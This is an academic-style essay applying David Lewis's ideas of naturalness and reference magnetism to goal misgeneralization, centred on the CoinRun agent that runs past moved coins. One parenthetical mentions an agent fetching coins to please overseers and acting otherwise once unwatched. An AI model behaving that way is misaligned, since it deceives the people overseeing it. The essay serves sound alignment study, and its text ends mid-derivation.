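# Naturalness and reference magnetism in choosing between rival goals for a trained agent

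## The coin-collecting agent and the problem of assigning it a goal

Naturalness, as the American philosopher David Lewis used the word, is the degree to which a property marks real similarity among the things that have it. Being green is more natural than being either green or heavier than a piano, because having the second property doesn't make a green leaf and a grey truck alike. Lewis thought that when a person's use of a word fits several possible meanings, the most natural one is, other things being equal, the right one. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism. It also applies to the contents of desires, so it bears on a problem in machine learning, where engineers train a software agent by rewarding it and then have to say what goal the agent has ended up with.

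Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a version of CoinRun, one of a set of video games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs actions. It starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode; nothing else gives a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

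The researchers then put the coin at random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it mostly ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level, although it had only ever been rewarded for getting the coin.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one rewarded in training. It differs from ordinary failure, in which a system stops doing anything sensible when it meets something unfamiliar, and from a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers intended.

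Langosco and colleagues call the reward the agent trained on the intended objective, R, and the reward it afterwards appears to optimise the behavioural objective, R′. Their formal definition compares two hypotheses about a trajectory τ, the course of one episode. On one hypothesis the system is an agent pursuing some reward function. On the other it is a "device", a fixed policy that need not be optimising anything. Each hypothesis gives τ a probability, averaged over the possible reward functions or the possible policies, with each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. If the system earns little reward in the new levels, and the agent hypothesis on average gives its trajectories the higher probability, its goal has misgeneralized. One can then ask which goal it has, using Bayes' rule:

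η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of a reward function and p(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing that function. If two reward functions make everything the agent has done equally likely, the likelihoods cancel, and the odds between the two goals stay the same as before anyone watched the agent play. So in the cases where the choice of goal is hard, it depends entirely on the prior. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

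*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that doesn't use reward functions. It counts a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well there. A goal has misgeneralized when the system has the abilities the intended goal requires, but behaves inconsistently with that goal and consistently with another. The definition also covers systems that don't play games, such as the language model Gopher. The researchers gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, in which the model had to ask the user for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

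Shah and colleagues say explicitly that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in the same setting, and that their definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. That is sensible for a definition meant for spotting failures, but showing that a system satisfies it doesn't settle which goal the system really has.

### Three candidate goals

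A goal ascription is a statement of what an agent wants or pursues, offered to make sense of its behaviour. Take three of them for the CoinRun agent. It wants to reach the coin; or it wants to go right; or it wants to reach the coin until deployment and to go right from then on. (Deployment is the point at which training stops and people put the system to use. In the experiment, the levels with the moved coin stand in for it.)

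| Candidate goal | Fits behaviour in training, with the coin at the right-hand end | Fits later behaviour, with the coin moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the coin | Yes | No, on the face of it |
| Go right | Yes | Yes |
| Coin until deployment, then right | Yes | Yes |

These three goals are not the only candidates. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they ran further tests to separate that goal from going right. But three are enough to show the problem. Training cannot distinguish them, because reaching the coin meant going right in every training level. The test with the moved coin counts against "reach the coin" but does not help choose between the other two.

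Those two goals differ in one kind of case. If someone had shown the agent a moved coin before deployment, an agent with the switching goal should have gone for the coin, and an agent that simply wanted to go right should have run past it. The experiment didn't test this, because the agent met no moved coins until training was over. What it would have done is a fact about its dispositions, meaning what it would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises.

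In the neighbouring field of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, the standard name for this predicament is unidentifiability. Langosco and colleagues adopt a distinction from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Some reward functions are indistinguishable because they express the same preferences in different numbers, as when every reward is doubled, and this ambiguity is harmless. Others are "experimentally" unidentifiable, meaning that they fit everything observed equally well but would reward different conduct in some further situation. The three candidates for CoinRun are of this second kind.

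The switching goal fits everything the agent did, in training and after, whereas "reach the coin", a sensible proposal, does not. Yet the switching goal is gerrymandered, with unlike parts joined by an arbitrary condition, and nobody is tempted to believe the agent has it. The table does not rule it out. If something else does, we can ask whether the same consideration also bears on the choice between the two sensible goals.

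### Grue

The gerrymandered goal has a famous precedent in "grue", a predicate that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in lectures in 1953. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue, since t has not yet come. Each observation therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first examined after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Goodman (1983) wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere", so it is pointless to say that good predictions follow past regularities unless one can say which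 regularities.

A gerrymandered goal can be built like Goodman's "grue", with episodes in place of emeralds and deployment in place of the time t. An episode satisfies this goal if the agent reaches the coin before deployment, or the right-hand end of the level from deployment onward. Every training episode in which the agent got the coin also counts as a success under this goal.

The parallel with grue fails in one respect, which makes the problem worse. When t passes and the next emerald is green, as everyone expects, the grue hypothesis is refuted. The CoinRun agent's behavior after deployment was equivalent to the emerald turning blue. It counted against "reach the coin" and supported the gerrymandered goal, whose only surviving rival in the table is "go right".

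The form of a goal's description cannot by itself show whether the goal is gerrymandered, because that form depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Forbidding goals that mention a date or an event such as deployment therefore does not solve the problem. Goodman made the corresponding point about grue. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t that are blue and to other things that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen". Similarly, suppose the basic targets are coin-before-deployment-and-right-after and right-before-deployment-and-coin-after. "Reach the coin" then has to be described as the first target before deployment and the second after it, so it is now the goal that looks like a patchwork.

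Nor is a switch between targets enough to convict. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. The best policy there is to go for shields while monsters are about and for apples once they are gone. That is a conditional policy, and a perfectly sensible one, because the monsters are what make shields worth having. Nothing about deployment makes the right-hand end of a level worth having. (The gerrymandered goal is also not a case of deception. An agent that fetched coins in training to keep its overseers happy, and ran right once they had stopped watching, would have had one goal all along.)

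Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in far more past predictions. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis based the difference on the properties themselves rather than on linguistic history. He applied this idea to desires as well as predictions, holding that natural properties are more eligible to be what someone wants.

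### Interpretation

That proposal belongs to a larger theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and, to begin with, nothing about his mind. The physical facts include how he moves, what every part of him is made of, his whole history, and how things in him depend on one another, so they cover what he would do as well as what he does. Interpretation, in Lewis's sense, is the task of working out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The CoinRun agent has no language, so interpreting it involves only beliefs and desires.

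Lewis lists six principles that constrain the solution, and two of them apply directly to the agent. The Rationalization Principle requires us to attribute beliefs and desires that give the subject good reasons for what it does. Ideally, its actions should have the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. The Principle of Charity requires us to attribute the beliefs and desires the subject ought to have, making allowance for its history. If Karl's evidence and training would have misled anyone, a charitable interpretation attributes the resulting mistakes to him.

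Charity of this kind explains the hedge in the table. Running past a coin is a poor way to get it unless the agent believes the coin is somewhere else. One could argue that an agent that has always found the coin at the far end of the level might reasonably expect to find it there again. In that case, "reach the coin" combined with a false belief fits the later behaviour. This reading looks strained when the coin is in plain view on the screen, but it shows why Lewis solves for beliefs and desires together. Behaviour is evidence for or against a desire only given some assumption about the agent's beliefs.

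A network that plays one video game may not have beliefs and desires at all. Lewis took the principles from the common-sense theory of persons, and allowed that something that didn't more or less conform to them might have no attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's problem to machines and avoids this difficulty by using a weaker sense of "goal", in which a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees, whether or not it has a mind. He replaces Karl's physics with the computational facts: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. This seems the right way to proceed with CoinRun, but it has a drawback. Applying the principle of charity involves considering what we would have wanted in the subject's place, and it is not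 obvious what that means for a network that has only ever played a platform game.

### What fixes a goal and what predicts behaviour

Someone who asks what the CoinRun agent's goal is may want to know what it will do next, such as whether it will stop if the coin is on a ledge halfway along, or what makes it true that it has one goal and not another. These questions are easy to confuse because the same evidence bears on both. Lewis distinguished them. He said that his question about Karl's beliefs and desires was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out what Karl believes and desires. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that question.

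*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), a recent defence of Lewis's theory, explains the idea by comparing it to measuring temperature. We assign numbers to temperatures because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the temperatures. Likewise, on Lewis's view, we assign contents to a subject's inner states to track what causes those states and what they cause. Fit with these causal roles comes first. More than one assignment will fit, so other principles, of which naturalness supplies only one, serve mainly to break ties. The assignment that does best overall is then correct by definition, and no further fact about Karl determines whether it is correct. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) calls it "ipso facto correct".

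We can predict the agent's behavior perfectly without answering this question. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can run it on a new level and see what it does, without mentioning a goal. Someone can also have the right interpretation and predict badly. Lewis describes a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number stored in register 17. One unit is defective, so the state no longer plays its usual part. Lewis argues that it is still the state of having that number in the register, because that is what it is in calculators of that model generally. Someone who used this correct description to predict what the faulty unit would display could easily be wrong.

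Lewis used naturalness to address what makes a goal ascription true. Prediction provides a good deal of evidence about this, because an interpretation has to fit what the agent does and would do. We can get more of this evidence for a machine than for Karl. Chalmers points out that we can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm an AI system runs and of what it would do under various conditions, which we can't have for a human brain. But if we had all of this evidence and the best interpretations still tied, some giving the agent the goal of reaching the coin and others the goal of going right, then on Lewis's account its goal would be indeterminate between the two. Predicting its next move more accurately could not change that.

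## How Lewis's constraint rules out gerrymandered goals

Lewis brought naturalness into the theory of desire because he thought that too many interpretations of a subject fit its behaviour, even if we know what it would do in every situation. He argues for this in the last section of *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), using a model he admits is oversimplified. An interpretation consists of two functions, C and V. C assigns a probability to each possible world, which is a complete way things could be, and represents how the subject would form beliefs from any evidence it might receive. V assigns each world a number for how desirable it is, and represents the subject's basic values.

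After evidence e, the subject's beliefs are the probabilities that C gives conditional on e. The desirability of an action b is then a weighted average of V over the worlds w in which the subject receives e and does b:

D(b | e) = Σ C(w | e and b) · V(w)

C and V rationalise an action if no alternative scores higher. They fit the subject if, after every possible course of evidence, the subject would do something that they rationalise. For the CoinRun agent, a course of evidence is a sequence of screens and an action is a move in the game, so fit also depends on what the agent would do in levels that nobody builds.

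V stays the same as evidence comes in. Elliott, spelling the model out, notes that when evidence takes a subject from one state to another, the later state should have the content of the earlier one, updated on that evidence. So an interpreter using this model can't say that the agent wanted the coin during training and acquired a new desire to go right at deployment. The switch has to be part of one standing goal, which the agent already had while it was collecting coins. (Lewis lists changes in basic values among the things he left out for simplicity.)

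### Exchanging worlds

Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, considers the hypothesis that what she wanted was soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it, and that she now believes she has got some. Take two worlds in which Mary has exactly the same experiences and does exactly the same things throughout her life. In one of them, soup stays soup when nobody observes it. In the other, it becomes a kangaroo. Lewis calls such worlds equivalent. Here are two interpretations of Mary, with probabilities conditional on her evidence and on her ordering the soup:

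| Interpretation | Soup stays soup | Soup becomes a kangaroo | Expected value of ordering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 | 9 |
| After exchanging the pairs | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 | 9 |

The probabilities add up to 1.0 in both rows. If the best alternative on the menu has an expected value of 6, both interpretations make it rational for Mary to order the soup. On the second interpretation, Mary is nearly certain that her soup is a part-time kangaroo, and she wants it to be one.

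The exchange works because Mary could get no evidence that distinguishes the two worlds and could do nothing to bring about one without the other, so they always enter the sum together. Fit therefore depends only on the total probability of each set of equivalent worlds and the average value within the set. An interpreter can also change the values without exchanging the pairs. If we leave the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 but give ordinary soup a value of 0 and kangaroo soup a value of 90, the average is still 9. Mary now has sensible expectations, but she orders soup in the hope of getting the unlikely kangaroo soup.

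Asking her what she wanted doesn't help, because she will say ordinary mushroom soup and, as Schwarz points out, she may believe that "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo. The same trick works on beliefs. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson matches each world where all emeralds are green with the nearest world where all are grue, and swaps their probabilities and values. If the subject never comes across the emeralds that would be blue, her behaviour fits a firm belief that all emeralds are grue as well as it fits the belief that all are green.

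### Putnam's argument and Lewis's answer

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued for a similar result about language. Suppose that the correct interpretation of our words is whichever one makes our total theory of the world true. Take a theory consisting of two sentences, "There is some soup" and "All soup is hot." Let "soup" stand for a certain lamp post, and let "hot" stand for that lamp post and Mary. Both sentences are now true, even if the soup is cold. We can do the same for any consistent theory in any world that contains enough things, because nothing restricts which things a word may stand for. A theory that had passed every test then couldn't be false, which Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls incredible.

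We could add a requirement on interpretations, for example that a word must stand for whatever causes people to use it. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, because it only adds sentences containing the word "causes", which are as easy to reinterpret as the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to satisfy the requirement itself, not just make a sentence about the requirement true.

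The requirement he favoured concerns the things that words stand for. Only natural classes, a small minority, are eligible to be what a predicate stands for. Lewis took this idea from G. H. Merrill, who had treated eligibility as all or nothing, and made it a matter of degree. The metal things are a less eligible class than the silver things, the green things are worse, and the grue things are worse again, though even they are far better than the countless classes with no unity at all. (Lewis suggests that the less eligible classes are the ones that take longer chains of definition to reach from the properties of fundamental physics.)

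Fit can outweigh eligibility. People can refer to grue things because they introduced the word "grue" with an explicit definition, and reading it as "green" or "blue" would make nonsense of what they say with it. The best interpretation balances fit and eligibility, and Lewis concedes that how much weight each should get is vague. He thought a sensible realist could accept the resulting moderate indeterminacy.

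### Eligible desires

Lewis said it would be better to start with attitudes and go on to language, and he does this in *New Work* when he applies eligibility to thought. There, eligibility is part of the principle of charity, which includes a presumption that the contents of beliefs and desires are not severely unnatural. Lewis contrasts a desire for long life with a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks. A woman who is sure, correctly, that she was born on a Tuesday would behave the same way with either desire. She has the ordinary one because its content is more natural. For the same reason, Mary wants soup and not kangaroo soup.

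On Lewis's theory, the best interpretation of a person is correct by definition, and naturalness is part of what makes it the best. (For this reason, he also rejected the idea that properties are natural because we think about them.) He was not making the psychological claim that people happen to want fairly natural things. We could check that claim only if we had a way to find out what people want that didn't already rely on naturalness, and he thought there was none. So for Lewis, the claim that the CoinRun agent lacks the switching goal follows from what it is to have a goal, and is not a guess about what neural networks usually learn.

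### Adding and quadding

Lewis applies the same reasoning to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke used to illustrate an argument of Wittgenstein's. Quadding two numbers gives their sum unless either number is above a certain bound, say 1,000, in which case it gives 5. Quadding 20 and 30 gives 50, but quadding 20 and 3,000 gives 5. When a student who has never worked with a number above 1,000 sees a plus sign, we all believe that she intends to add. But every answer she has given is also correct for quadding. An ingenious interpreter could read anything she says about her intentions, and anything we find in her brain, as an instruction to quadd.

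Lewis points out that she might not add the larger numbers even if someone asked her to. She might put her homework aside and complain that the problems were too hard, and that wouldn't show that she had never intended to add.

Lewis defends what he calls the naive solution. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, and to quadd is to do something different. Nothing in the student amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. This only works if instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, and Lewis uses the theory of natural properties to guarantee this. Unlike having unit charge, addition isn't perfectly natural. But Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction" because its answer is either the sum, if the numbers are small, or 5, if one of them is big.

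A person can still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who explicitly decides that it would be fun to tease the philosophers by quadding from tomorrow onwards. That decision fits badly with an intention to add, so it can outweigh the presumption in favour of adding. The student has made no such decision. Her states fit either interpretation, and that is enough for her to intend to add, because the presumption stands unless something outweighs it. Lewis's account therefore doesn't need a positive fact about her that favours addition, and the puzzle seemed hard because nobody could find one.

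### Coin until deployment, then rightward

Running past a moved coin before deployment would count against the switching goal only if the agent believed that deployment hadn't started. Nothing on the screen shows whether it has, and since the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the agent could take a moved coin as a sign that training was over. Suppose that it values success at 10 and that, on seeing a moved coin, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to deployment having begun. Running right then has an expected value of 9.5 and stopping for the coin 0.5, so the agent runs right, just as it would if it had only ever wanted to go right. When the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same route. An odd desire combined with a convenient belief therefore fits whatever "go right" fits in this game, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

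Episodes in which the agent reaches a coin have something in common, and so do episodes in which it reaches the right-hand end. But an early episode of coin-reaching and a late episode of wall-reaching have in common only that each satisfies one half of the switching goal. This makes the switching goal disjunctive, and so less natural than either simple goal. It also refers to deployment, which has nothing to do with coins or walls. Inventing words like "grue" and "bleen" to make the switching goal simple to state wouldn't change this, because Lewis's comparison depends on what the episodes have in common.

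"Go right" fits at least as well as the switching goal and is more natural, so it is the better interpretation however fit and naturalness are weighed against each other. Lewis never said how to weigh them, which we would need to know to compare the switching goal with "reach the coin", which is more natural but fits worse unless we add a false belief about where the coin is. But we can rule out the switching goal without that comparison, because "go right" is already a better interpretation. Neither of the two simple goals has a disjunction that the other lacks, so the same argument can't decide between them.

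For the switching goal to be the right ascription after all, something would have to make "go right" fit badly, as the decision to tease the philosophers makes "adding" fit badly. Imagine that the engineers put a small mark in the corner of the screen from deployment onwards. If the agent went out of its way to fetch moved coins whenever the mark was absent, and ran past them whenever it was present, "go right" would be wrong about the unmarked levels and "reach the coin" would be wrong about the marked ones. One fetched coin wouldn't be enough, because it might be a slip. The same pattern in many new layouts would be hard to explain away. The agent's history could add to the case: if the engineers had rewarded it for coins in unmarked levels and for reaching the right-hand end in marked ones, charity would lead us to expect a goal with two halves. (Whether that goal concerned deployment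 or only the mark would be a further question of the same kind.)

Without a mark or some other cue, an agent that sees only the screen cannot provide evidence like this. If its network hasn't changed and it receives the same screens before and after deployment, it will behave the same way, or at least choose actions with the same probabilities. So no positive evidence supported the switching goal in the actual experiment. The agent did behave differently towards coins after deployment, but the coins had moved, which can explain the difference.

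### The saucer of mud

Charity excludes some desires for reasons unrelated to naturalness. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, lists several limits that common-sense psychology sets on interpretation. Some concern which hypotheses a person finds plausible before seeing any evidence, and some exclude gerrymandered contents. Others limit what people want for its own sake, excluding, for example, "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud". We could understand a potter or a biologist who wanted a saucer of mud for some purpose, but not someone who wanted it for no further reason.

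We could also misinterpret Mary as wanting a saucer of mud and believing that ordering mushroom soup is the way to get one. This interpretation is implausible because people don't have basic desires for mud. Naturalness doesn't help rule it out since, as Schwarz observes, a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup.

Schwarz suspects that restrictions of this ordinary kind could serve most of the purposes for which Lewis wanted naturalness. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual than a desire for mud, so common-sense psychology can exclude it directly. Lewis derived such exclusions from a general principle about objective naturalness, and he thought that discovering which properties are natural was ultimately a task for physics. Schwarz doubts that common sense gives physics such authority over what people believe and desire.

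This is a reasonable doubt about Mary, but it is less convincing about the CoinRun agent. We know a great deal about what people do and don't want, but we have no comparable knowledge about networks trained on platform games. For a person, wanting to go right for its own sake would be very strange, perhaps as strange as wanting mud, yet it is a leading candidate for what the agent wants. The nearest thing we have to a list of normal desires for the agent is its history of rewards, which doesn't distinguish between the three candidate goals. If anything rules out the switching goal, it has to be naturalness or something that plays the same role.

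### The dispute over what Lewis held

Philosophers disagree about how much of this Lewis believed. On a common reading, he held that a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, takes the account in *Putnam's Paradox* to be Lewis's own. That account keeps Putnam's starting point, that the correct interpretation is the one that makes our total theory true or nearly true, and adds an eligibility requirement.

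Schwarz argues that Lewis never accepted this theory. Everywhere else, Lewis explained the meanings of sentences by conventions about when to utter them, and explained the conventions by people's beliefs and expectations. He had worked out most of that view before he came to believe in natural properties, around 1983, and he never announced that he was giving it up. *Putnam's Paradox* itself opens with a warning that Lewis is discussing the problem on Putnam's terms. On Schwarz's reading, naturalness does nearly all its work in fixing the contents of thoughts, and even there Lewis could have dropped it without much damage. (The exception is its role in settling the meanings of sentences too long and complicated for anyone to use.)

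Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, reply that Lewis meant what he wrote. They think the two theories are compatible, because conventions settle when whole sentences are true, while naturalness settles what individual words refer to. They also cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate content requires reference magnetism. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that the letters are consistent with naturalness affecting words indirectly, through its effect on thoughts. He admits that a footnote in another of Lewis's papers counts against his interpretation, but is still 80 to 90 per cent confident in it.

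Weatherson takes a middle position. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, and what is reasonable affects which interpretations are charitable. Charitable interpretation fixes the contents of thoughts, and those contents fix the meanings of words. "Use plus naturalness" is therefore a good rule of thumb for working out what a word means, but it isn't Lewis's theory.

We can set most of this dispute aside for goals, because goals are attitudes and all of these writers accept that Lewis gave naturalness some part in fixing the contents of attitudes. But two of their points are about attitudes, and so affect goals.

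One objection, from Stalnaker, is that it's unclear what the requirement constrains when all we have to interpret is a pattern of behaviour. An interpreter of a language must match each predicate with a reasonably natural property, but behaviour has no predicates to match. Lewis has the beginnings of an answer. He took the content of a desire to be a property that the subject wants to have, such as living a long time, and we can ask how natural a property is whether or not the subject has a word for it. But his model represents desires by V, which assigns a number to every world without reference to properties, and Schwarz remarks that Lewis says very little about how the naturalness of properties is meant to constrain such functions. The gap is smaller for a goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, because V then simply divides the worlds into successes and failures, and we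 can ask how natural that division is.

Weatherson makes the other, more troublesome point. He thinks Lewis used "natural" in two senses, and that a property can be natural in one sense but not the other. In the metaphysical sense, natural properties make things really resemble each other and appear in the laws of nature. In the second sense, a property is natural if it is reasonable to project it from observed cases to unobserved ones without first needing evidence that this is safe. An example is the property of living in a world where all emeralds are green, compared with the property of living in a world where all emeralds are grue. Neither makes things resemble each other much, because everything in such a world has it, even the sparrows. Yet it is much more reasonable to believe that one lives in the green world. Weatherson concludes that the contents of attitudes depend on what is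 reasonable to project, and he leaves open whether that depends on how humans actually project.

The case against the switching goal relied on the claim that episodes of reaching a coin are alike. They obviously look alike to a person watching the screen, but it is less obvious that they are alike in the metaphysical sense. Lewis's best examples of properties that make things alike in that sense were ones such as mass and charge, whereas a coin in a video game is a pattern of coloured pixels.

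## How far behaviour in untested levels settles the goal

We need naturalness to choose between "reach the coin" and "go right" only if the two goals fit the agent equally well. Both fit its behaviour in training equally well, but fit also depends on what the agent would do in other situations, such as a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along. Lewis says that a subject's states have their causal roles in the subject as he is now, and also "as he might have been under other circumstances".

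On the last day of training, the network's weights already fixed how likely it was to stop for a coin on a ledge, although it had never seen a coin there. If it would have run past, then the goal "reach the coin", combined with true beliefs about where the coin was, already fitted it badly, even though it was still collecting coins reliably. When researchers later moved the coins, they discovered something that was already true of the agent. So the two goals could match all the observed behaviour equally well even though one fitted the agent better.

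But we can't take the definition quite literally, because a network like this one returns an action for every arrangement of pixels, including random static, and no goal would make sense of all those actions. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, sets out a theory of the same kind that counts only what the subject would do in close possibilities. Elliott stresses that Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational. Levels with a moved coin are surely close enough to count, since they contain the same enemies, obstacles and coin.

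Experiments can break ties of this sort. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh describe in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) how one experiment leaves a whole set of reward functions that would explain the agent's behaviour, and how a second experiment in a different environment can shrink the set. Engineers can do the same to a trained network by running it in new levels. (For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers did this to agents from over 100 training procedures, with more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.)

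Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which levels are useful for this. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" is the true goal R, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal R̃ that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy π that does as well as possible by the proxy also does as well as possible by the true goal:

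argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

Here V is a policy's expected reward in that level under the given goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that earns the maximum expected reward under the proxy goal earns less than the maximum under the true goal. The original CoinRun training had no distinguishing levels.

### The CoinRun tests

Langosco and colleagues ran the original experiments on this question. They trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agents tended to run past moved coins in repeated training runs with different random starting points.

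They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some fraction of the levels, and a fraction of just 2% made a large difference. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username) is an earlier account of the same experiments. A reader called adamShimi remarked there that the 2% had cut the failures to about a third.

An agent that ignored the coin in 2% of its CoinRun training levels would lose at most 2% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a small loss can be too little to rule out the wrong goal. If training accepts any policy within some margin of the best one, and the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy make up no more of the training than that margin, then training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can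 happen, and in CoinRun it mostly didn't happen at 2%.

The agents in this series have different weights from the original, so their behaviour isn't evidence of what the original would do. But it does show that a network of the same design can learn to pursue a coin wherever it lies.

An agent running to the end of a level will hit some coins by luck, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would collect it. The original agent did slightly better than that. Shah and colleagues tested this more directly by making the coin invisible when they repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and a network that, unlike the original, had some memory. Over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each, their agents also ran to the end and mostly missed moved coins. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so most of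 the coins they collected must have been in their way. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agents learned to fetch it from anywhere in the level. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it ignored moved coins too.

The original agent's small advantage over a blind policy may come from a faint attraction to coins, or from some other effect, such as the extra pixels changing when the agent jumps. If it is an attraction, the best-fitting goal would be mostly to go right, with a slight liking for coins. Wanting two things to different degrees is not a gerrymandered goal. But Shah and colleagues found no sign of this liking in their agents, and Lewis's theory allows enough error to cover a few unexplained detours, so the detours are weak evidence for it.

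Moving right is also a different goal from getting to the end wall, where the coin had always been. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back.

One of the network's two outputs, the "critic", does seem to favour the wall. It estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training procedure uses these estimates to improve the other output, the "actor", which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just to the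 left of the wall, but the actor went on past that point.

On Lewis's account, the critic's estimates don't show what the agent wants, even though they are computed inside the network and engineers call them values. The agent's values, Lewis's V, have to rationalise what it does, and the critic has no part in choosing moves once training is over. If the agent had valued what the critic rates highly, it wouldn't have left the wall 114 times out of 114.

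### Switching by date and switching by position

These dispositions also bear on the gerrymandered goal, "coin until deployment, then right". Suppose training ended on a Friday and deployment began the following Monday. The network had its final weights by Friday evening, and would already have run past a coin on a ledge if shown one. An agent that wanted coins until Monday, and knew it was Friday, would have stopped for the coin. A test on Monday would show what the network would have done on Friday, since it responds to the same screens in the same way on both days.

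So behaviour refutes the switching goal if the agent has true beliefs about the date. An interpreter can still attribute the goal by also attributing the belief that a moved coin is a sign of deployment. But then the date makes no difference to what the agent does. On both Friday and Monday, it goes for the coin when the coin is at the end and goes right when it isn't.

An interpreter could treat that pattern itself as the agent's goal, which would be to reach the coin if it is at the right-hand end and otherwise to reach the right-hand end. This goal mentions no date and needs no strange belief. When the coin is at the right-hand end, reaching it and going right usually require the same behaviour, but a level could separate them by putting the coin on a high platform at that end, with a clear floor running underneath it to the wall. If the agent took the floor, the conditional goal would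 no longer fit its behaviour. The interpreter could then change the condition to "if the coin is exactly where training put it", and the goal would match "go right" again. With enough changes of this kind, no level is left in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

They are still different goals. If the coin is in its usual place and the agent jumps over it and lands against the wall, the agent has achieved "go right" but failed at the conditional goal. But if the agent has no reason to jump over the coin, its behaviour will never show which of the two goals it has. Eligibility alone must then decide between them, and it counts against the conditional goal, which is as disjunctive as the date-switching one.

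### Wanting the coin and being wrong about it

"Reach the coin" has fit the agent's behaviour badly so far, but only on the assumption that the agent has true beliefs about where the coin is. A defender of this goal can say that the agent wants the coin but is mistaken about where it is. Perhaps the agent is sure that coins are always at the far right, or perhaps it can't see them anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues come close to the second suggestion in their introduction, where they write that an agent trained on a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere".

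Take an agent that values the coin at 10 and has a coin-like object beside its path. Let q be the probability it gives to that object being the coin, and suppose it is sure that otherwise the coin is at the far right. If it runs straight on, it can expect 10(1 − q). If it checks the object first, it gets the coin either way, minus the cost c of the detour. Running past is therefore rational only if

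10(1 − q) ≥ 10 − c, which means q ≤ c/10.

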